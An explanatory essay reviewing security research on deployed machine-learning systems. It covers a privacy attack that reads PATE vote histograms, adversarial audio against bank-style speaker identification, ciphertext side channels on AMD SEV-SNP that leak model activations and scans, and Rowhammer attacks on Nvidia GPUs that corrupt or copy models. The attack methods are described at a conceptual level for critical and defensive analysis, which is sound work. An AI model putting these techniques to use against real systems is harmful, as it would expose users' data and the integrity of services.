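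Recent work has confirmed this distinction between protecting training data and protecting later inputs in other systems. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) trained a small language model with differential privacy at ε values of 2, 4 and 8. At all three levels, the model's internal values revealed every time which of 1,500 new prompts had produced them. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) treats protection for training data and for later inputs as separate guarantees, each with its own mechanism. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, warns that private training does not automatically protect a new user's query.

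Wang and colleagues used census records to show what a vote histogram could reveal about the person in the query. They trained 250 teachers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, after removing the columns on education. About 1 percent of the people in the dataset held a PhD. The teachers had been trained on few of them and tended to disagree about them, so the attacker labelled a person as a PhD holder whenever 75 percent or fewer of the teachers agreed. On a test set with equal numbers of PhD holders and others, 75 percent of the people labelled as PhD holders held one.

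In this first version, the attacker saw the histograms directly. In a second version, the attacker had to recover them from repeated answers, with a budget of 1.9. The results were similar, but this version covered only 20 people. The budget does little to limit the attacker, who needs only a rough estimate. By the least favourable accounting in the 2018 paper, a budget of 1.9 allows more than 100 repeats. Out of 100 answers, someone on whom 60 percent of the teachers agree would get the leading label about 81 times, and someone at the 75 percent threshold about 99 times.

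The attack would be much less precise outside the balanced test set. Its 75 percent precision on that set means that it flags PhD holders three times as often as other people. In the full population, where 1 percent hold a PhD, only about 3 percent of the people it flags would be PhD holders. Wang and colleagues also mention race, gender, age and religion as attributes that votes could reveal, but they tested only education.

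### Is this a breach of privacy?

Wang and colleagues accept that their attack does not break the differential privacy guarantee. They still call it a breach, because the system was meant to release one label about income and its answers also expose information about education, which was not part of the query. They say this "clearly violates" what users expect of privacy. That is plausible, since few people who are told a service is private would ask which of two people it protects. But the paper cites no research on what users expect, so this premise rests on intuition.

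One could object that the PhD inference relies only on general patterns, which differential privacy deliberately permits. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) describes differential privacy as letting algorithms learn how data relates to predictions without memorising facts about any individual. If a medical study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can infer that a particular smoker is at risk, whether or not that smoker took part. Most people would not say the study breached the smoker's privacy. The PhD inference has the same structure, and it would work equally well on someone who never contributed data. If every PhD holder withdrew from the training set, the attack would probably become more accurate, because the teachers would have no examples of such people to learn from.

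The objection is right about how the system treats its training data, but it doesn't settle whether the service treats the person in the query properly. A medical study publishes a pattern and leaves others to apply it, whereas a PATE service applies the pattern to one person's record. By answering the same question hundreds of times, the service also discloses more about the result than its designers intended. Any complaint that person has would be about those answers, and adding more noise to protect the training data would not address it.

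A more serious problem is that the attacker must already know the person's age, working hours, marital status and other details to write the query. The votes depend only on those details and on teachers trained on other people's data, so they add no new facts about the person, only knowledge of how such details usually relate to education. Anyone with census data that included education could train a model to predict it directly, and might do better than the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that their attacker needs no such data, but they do not compare the two approaches. The leak would matter more where comparable data is not public, as with many medical conditions. An attacker who knew a patient's routine details could then use patterns found only in the hospital's private records. Nobody has tested the attack in that setting, so the paper has much stronger evidence that votes leak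 information than that the leak harms anyone.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to store each answer and return it whenever the same query is repeated. The attacker would then see only one draw of the noise, however often they asked. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker could change the query slightly each time, for example by adding an hour to someone's working week, without affecting the votes much. The system also can't recognise a repeated query if encryption hides queries from it, as in the decentralised version of PATE. In their thesis, Wang considers grouping similar queries and limiting each group, but expects attackers to respond with inputs that look very different and still produce the same votes. Wang acknowledges that nobody has tested either the defence or the response.

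Wang and colleagues reject a limit on the total number of queries because, they say, ordinary clients need about as many as the attacker. The 2018 results only partly support this. The students needed 286 answers for MNIST and 3,098 for SVHN, and only a harder task with 150 labels needed more than 10,000. Ordinary clients also ask about many different inputs, so a limit on near-identical queries would affect them little. That limit is therefore the most promising of the defences, provided that the system can see the queries and detect altered copies.

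They also doubt that a smaller privacy budget would help, because the amount of budget an attack used was only weakly correlated with its error (−0.20). They take this to mean that attacks that used less budget are often more accurate, but a negative correlation means that those attacks had slightly larger errors. The correlation also comes from comparing runs of 10,000 queries each at different noise levels. At a fixed noise level, a smaller budget allows fewer repeated queries, which makes the estimate less accurate.

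Wang and colleagues attacked the plain noisy vote, without the refusal step in the 2018 version. That step declines to answer about people on whom the teachers disagree, but it would probably not stop the attack, because the refusals also depend on the votes. With the published settings for the census data, the system would answer about 40 percent of queries on which all 250 teachers agreed and about 19 percent of those on which they split evenly. An attacker could therefore estimate the level of agreement by counting refusals, although the heavier noise in this step means they would need to repeat the query more times.

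The last proposal is to train teachers that perform equally well on all groups, so that disagreement no longer indicates that someone belongs to a minority. This is the only proposal that addresses the cause, and it would also help with unequal accuracy. Tran and Fioretto found that PATE can make the student less accurate for some groups than for others, partly because noise is more likely to change the winning label when the teachers' vote is close. In the 60–40 example above, the student would receive the label with fewer votes 36 percent of the time. Low agreement can therefore give the same people worse predictions and less privacy. However, Wang and colleagues note that no method reliably makes models fair across subgroups.

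### Later work on private answers

Papernot studied repeated queries again in *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024), which measured the risk to people in the training data of PATE and three related systems. An attacker who could repeat the same query learned much more about whether a record was in the training data than one limited to ordinary queries. Control over queries therefore matters for both people, but differential privacy limits the leak only for the person in the training data.

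The number of people the vote leak could affect depends on how widely organisations use such systems. Wang and colleagues call PATE widely adopted, but Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) write in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that methods of this kind have "seen limited adoption". Their alternative matches the noise to how much a model's predictions vary when its training data changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it could answer a million queries with 87.79 percent accuracy, while an attacker guessing whether a given record was in the training data would be right at most 51.08 percent of the time. This guarantee also covers only the training data, and a service that can answer a million queries gives an attacker far more chances to repeat one.

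*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a separate guarantee for the person in the query. It draws on research on certified robustness, which proves that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within some distance of a given one. The prediction then cannot reveal which of those inputs the user submitted. This guarantee can be combined with differentially private training to protect both the person in the query and the people in the training data. It would help a user whose record the attacker is trying to work out, but the attacker in the census test already had the record and wanted to learn something missing from it.

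## Attacks on deployed models through the systems around them

The attack on PATE reveals information the system was meant to hide. Other attacks target integrity, which means that no attacker has altered or steered a model or its outputs. If a thief gets a bank's voice system to accept a stranger as a customer, the system has lost its integrity, even though the thief never changed the model's parameters.

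One way to do this is with an adversarial example, an input that an attacker alters on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. Let f be the model, x a recording that it classifies correctly, stored as a list of numbers, and δ the change the attacker adds. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The limit means that no number changes by more than ε, and ε here is unrelated to privacy. An attacker who wants the model to name a particular person t needs f(x + δ) = t, which is harder.

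Tiny changes can be enough because a recording contains many numbers, often 16,000 per second. Suppose a model's score for a speaker were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of average size 0.1. An attacker who knew the weights could change each number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of 16,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1.6 over one second of audio. Real models are more complicated, but anyone who knows the parameters can still calculate which changes raise the score and make them in one step or many small ones.

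### How a recording reaches the model

Much of the research on adversarial examples lets the attacker hand altered numbers straight to the model. A deployed system has several steps in between. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, followed a recording through a system that identifies speakers, as a bank might use to authenticate customers:

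1. Sound reaches the microphone as a wave.
2. The device filters out the highest frequencies and measures the wave 8,000 or 16,000 times a second.
3. Software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and calculates how much energy each has at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time.
4. The model takes the spectrogram as its input.
5. The model's last layer scores every known speaker, and the system returns the best match.

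An attacker can enter at several of these points. For example, if the customer's phone computes the spectrogram and sends it to the bank's server, an attacker can write a fake client that sends an altered spectrogram. But each step leaves traces in genuine audio, and an attacker who skips a step may fail to reproduce them.

In the system that Travers and colleagues tested, a real sound always produces a spectrogram whose two halves mirror each other. Attacks that directly edited the spectrogram broke this symmetry, and one line of code could detect them all. An attacker who knows about the check can edit both halves to match, but then needs a change about twice as large.

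A defender can make a similar check on high frequencies. Audio measured 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but real equipment removes most of what lies above about 7,000. An earlier attack hid its changes in that top band, where people hear less well. On 150 recordings, it cut the system's accuracy to 31.3 percent. With a filter at 7,000 hertz, accuracy under attack was 79.3 percent, and with one at 6,500 hertz it was 92 percent. The attack had not been redesigned to get past the filter, so these figures are probably close to the best a defender could hope for.

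### Inaudible changes and undetectable ones

Earlier attackers mostly tried to make changes that people could not hear. Travers and colleagues argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to escape detection. A bank's fraud investigator never hears the original recording, so the altered one only has to be plausible, meaning that a trained listener would believe it could have come from a real customer, perhaps on a bad line. And a change that nobody can hear may still be obvious in a spectrogram. The researchers call an attack surreptitious if it is plausible to listeners and passes the defender's checks at every stage.

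Their main attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, and submits altered digital audio. The defender can listen to it and analyse each stage. The model was Vggvox, which they trained to tell apart 2,484 speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and they attacked 1,000 of its recordings. The attacker looks for a change δ, within the limit ε, that maximises

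(1 − λ) × (the model's error on x + δ) − λ × ‖σ(x) − σ(x + δ)‖₂,

where σ computes the spectrogram and λ sets how much the attacker cares about concealment. (The paper prints λ and 1 − λ the other way round, but its results treat λ = 0 as the ordinary attack, which fits only this version.)

With λ at 0.25, an attacker who cut the model's accuracy to 40 percent needed to change the spectrogram only half as much as in the ordinary attack, but had to change the audio about 1.25 times as much. With λ at 0.75, the attacker had to change the audio so heavily to fool the model that the spectrogram changed more as well.

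Halving the change makes detection harder, but Travers and colleagues do not report running a detector on these recordings. They measured the distance between the altered spectrogram and the original, but a real defender does not have the original. They object to inaudibility for the same reason.

They tested plausibility on 119 online workers, who first heard six labelled examples and then rated 30 recordings as normal, abnormal or unsure. The workers rated an earlier attack that hides a command in a song as abnormal 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.2 percent for genuine but noisy recordings. With changes of at most 0.001, they rated both the ordinary attack and the concealed one as normal at rates within 4.75 percentage points of the rate for clean genuine recordings. They rated both attacks as normal more often than randomly chosen genuine recordings, but only because the researchers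 had picked clean recordings to alter.

Listeners rated the concealed attack abnormal 1.46 points less often than the ordinary one. With 119 listeners, that difference is only a few ratings, and the labelled examples had included the ordinary attack but not the concealed one. The study supports the claim that altered audio can sound plausible, but it does not show that either attack sounds better.

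The larger limitation for a bank is that the main tests only made the system identify a speaker as the wrong person. That could lock a customer out, but a thief needs to be identified as a particular customer. Travers and colleagues say that an attacker who knows the system can do this too, but they tested it only for an attacker without that knowledge, who has to prepare recordings on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the real one. Such recordings could cut accuracy from 93 percent to zero, but they required changes to the spectrogram 10 to 100 times larger than those made by an attacker with full knowledge. The recordings produced the intended name only 1.2 percent of the time.

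The rate rose to 6.4 percent when a match with any of five guessed names counted as correct. Travers and colleagues call this 160 times better than a random guess, but the fair comparison is with five random guesses, which makes it about 32 times better.

By 2025, voice cloning had become a more immediate threat to voice authentication. Software can generate speech in a customer's voice from a sample, and a thief can use it without knowing anything about the bank's model. Cloned speech is an ordinary sound wave, so it would pass the symmetry check, and defenders have to look for traces of synthesis instead. Requiring a second proof of identity means the bank doesn't have to rely on finding those traces, and it fits Papernot's call for stronger authentication.

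### What encrypted memory still reveals

The audio paper assumes that the bank's computers work as designed. In recent hardware research with colleagues other than Papernot, Lie examines cases where that assumption fails.

Cloud providers rent out confidential virtual machines, which extend the idea behind XOM from one program to a whole rented computer. The customer trusts the processor and its firmware but not the hypervisor, the provider's software that divides a physical machine among customers. The processor encrypts each customer's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a malicious hypervisor can still learn on SEV-SNP, AMD's version of this technology.

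SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks and mixes each block's physical address into the encryption, so the same contents encrypt differently at different addresses. At any one address, however, they always encrypt to the same result. As part of normal memory management, the hypervisor can also have the processor move data and re-encrypt it for its new address. A hypervisor can abuse these moves to make comparisons between blocks that the encryption was designed to prevent. The most common encrypted value usually stands for zeros, so the hypervisor can find the zeros without decrypting anything.

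In some language models, the position of the zeros depends on the prompt. Yan and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that applies ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The attacker can see only whether all four numbers in a block are zero, so the 13,824 values in a layer are reduced to 3,456 yes-or-no values. A linear model used these to predict the latitude and longitude of a place named in the prompt with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Earlier researchers had reached 0.896 using a model's full internal values.

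This test was partly a simulation, because Yan and colleagues ran the model normally and blurred its values to match what an attacker would see. Every prompt was the same question about a different place. The leak also depends on exact zeros. The original Llama uses a smoother function that seldom produces them, so the result does not apply to most language models. The evidence from medical data is more direct. On a running confidential machine, they recovered the shape of a patient's head from a CT scan, although they had to fit eight pieces together by hand.

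AMD acknowledges in its technical guidance that someone who can read encrypted memory may be able to deduce information about a customer's data. Yan and colleagues reported their attack in January 2025, and AMD confirmed the vulnerability. AMD says in *SEV Ciphertext Side Channel Attacks* that two research groups sent it reports. The other report was probably about the attack in *Heracles* (2025), which used the same weakness to extract cryptographic keys and passwords.

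The main fix is ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form. It requires a fifth-generation AMD server processor and a particular memory mode, and the customer has to request it. When Yan and colleagues checked Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025, none offered it. AMD could instead block the commands that move data, but providers need those commands to manage memory.

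AMD does not treat every such leak as a flaw. In *SNPeek*, a notice about another team's toolkit, AMD calls the techniques out of scope under its published threat model, though it also points to ciphertext hiding. AMD therefore does not promise customers that "confidential" covers everything the hypervisor can observe.

### Memory faults in graphics processors

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory can fail in ways an attacker can exploit. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of cells over and over, which can make charge leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits that the program has no permission to touch. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), including Lie, used Rowhammer in *GPUBreach* to take over an entire computer from an ordinary program running on an Nvidia GPU. The paper won a distinguished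 paper award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Papernot was a programme co-chair, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

The system relied on GPU memory to keep what the driver had written there, including page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. A flipped bit in one of these records can let a program control its own permissions and so access everything in GPU memory.

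The operating system also trusted the GPU. Nvidia's driver runs with the highest privileges on the main processor, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them. The IOMMU, a standard safeguard, limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, but it did not help because the driver read the false values from an area the GPU is allowed to use.

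To test the attack on machine learning, Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80 percent to about 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Running times changed by less than 7 percent. The models' parameters were intact, so checking them would not detect the attack. The attack is less stealthy than Lin and colleagues suggest, because an operator would soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong, but the cause would be hard to find. Lin and colleagues also copied a language model's parameters out of GPU memory.

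Lin and colleagues assumed that error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flips, was switched off. They found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such cards, where it takes up about 6 percent of memory and reduces speed by up to 10 percent. They recommended that Nvidia keep page tables apart from user data and make the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. These changes would block the two steps of the takeover without new hardware, but would not stop bits from flipping.

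Error correction is a weaker defence than it had seemed. In August 2026 Lin, Gururaj Saileshwar and two colleagues, without Lie, published GPUThor, an attack that takes over computers through four Nvidia workstation cards even with error correction on. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the correction can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but the attack flips bits faster than it can handle. The researchers recorded two cases in which three bits flipped and the correction silently produced a wrong value. On a card running a model, this could corrupt a parameter without anyone noticing.

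Nvidia advises customers to use error correction together with the IOMMU, watch for unusual error counts and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers say a complete fix requires stronger protection built into future memory. They found no bit flips on several newer types of GPU memory, so the problem does not affect every card used for AI.

### Did Lie's background shape the joint threat models?

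The systems thinking in Lie's work with Papernot may have come from Lie, whose earlier work on XOM and Prochlo dealt with similar problems. The hardware papers Relocate-Vote and GPUBreach cannot be its source, since both came after the joint papers on unlearning, audio and PATE.

The audio paper fits this account best. Travers and colleagues object to studying a model in isolation and ask researchers to define an attacker's goals and capabilities "at the system level, not at the model level". In their paper, the defender inspects every stage, and the attacker can exploit the division of work between phone and server.

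The PATE attack also resembles a side-channel attack, in which an attacker infers hidden information from what the designers left visible. XOM, for example, exposed memory addresses, and Prochlo made such addresses uninformative. In PATE, the attacker can see how often each label wins. Relocate-Vote also works by counting repeated values, but it came three years after the PATE paper, so any influence could have run from the joint work to Lie's hardware research.

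Papernot, however, was already using explicit attacker models. The audio paper cites his 2017 work on attacking models without access to their parameters, and a 2019 guide he co-wrote on testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. Travers and colleagues also cite earlier discussions of the idea that an attacker can enter at different stages, including a survey of attacks on speech systems that Papernot co-wrote. The feature that looks most like Lie's contribution therefore has a source in Papernot's work.

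The paper doesn't state who contributed what. It thanks members of Papernot's laboratory for their feedback, but that is little evidence of what Lie did. Students may have supplied some of the ideas. The scale from overt to surreptitious attacks comes from physical penetration testing, in which testers break into buildings to test their security, and Travers could have introduced it as easily as either professor.

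*Machine Unlearning* is the hardest of the joint papers to reconcile with the claim, because it assumes that the provider can be trusted, which conflicts with XOM. Papernot helped to drop that assumption in a later paper without Lie. Both men were probably interested in how whole systems fail before they began working together, which would help to explain why they collaborated but not who supplied which idea.
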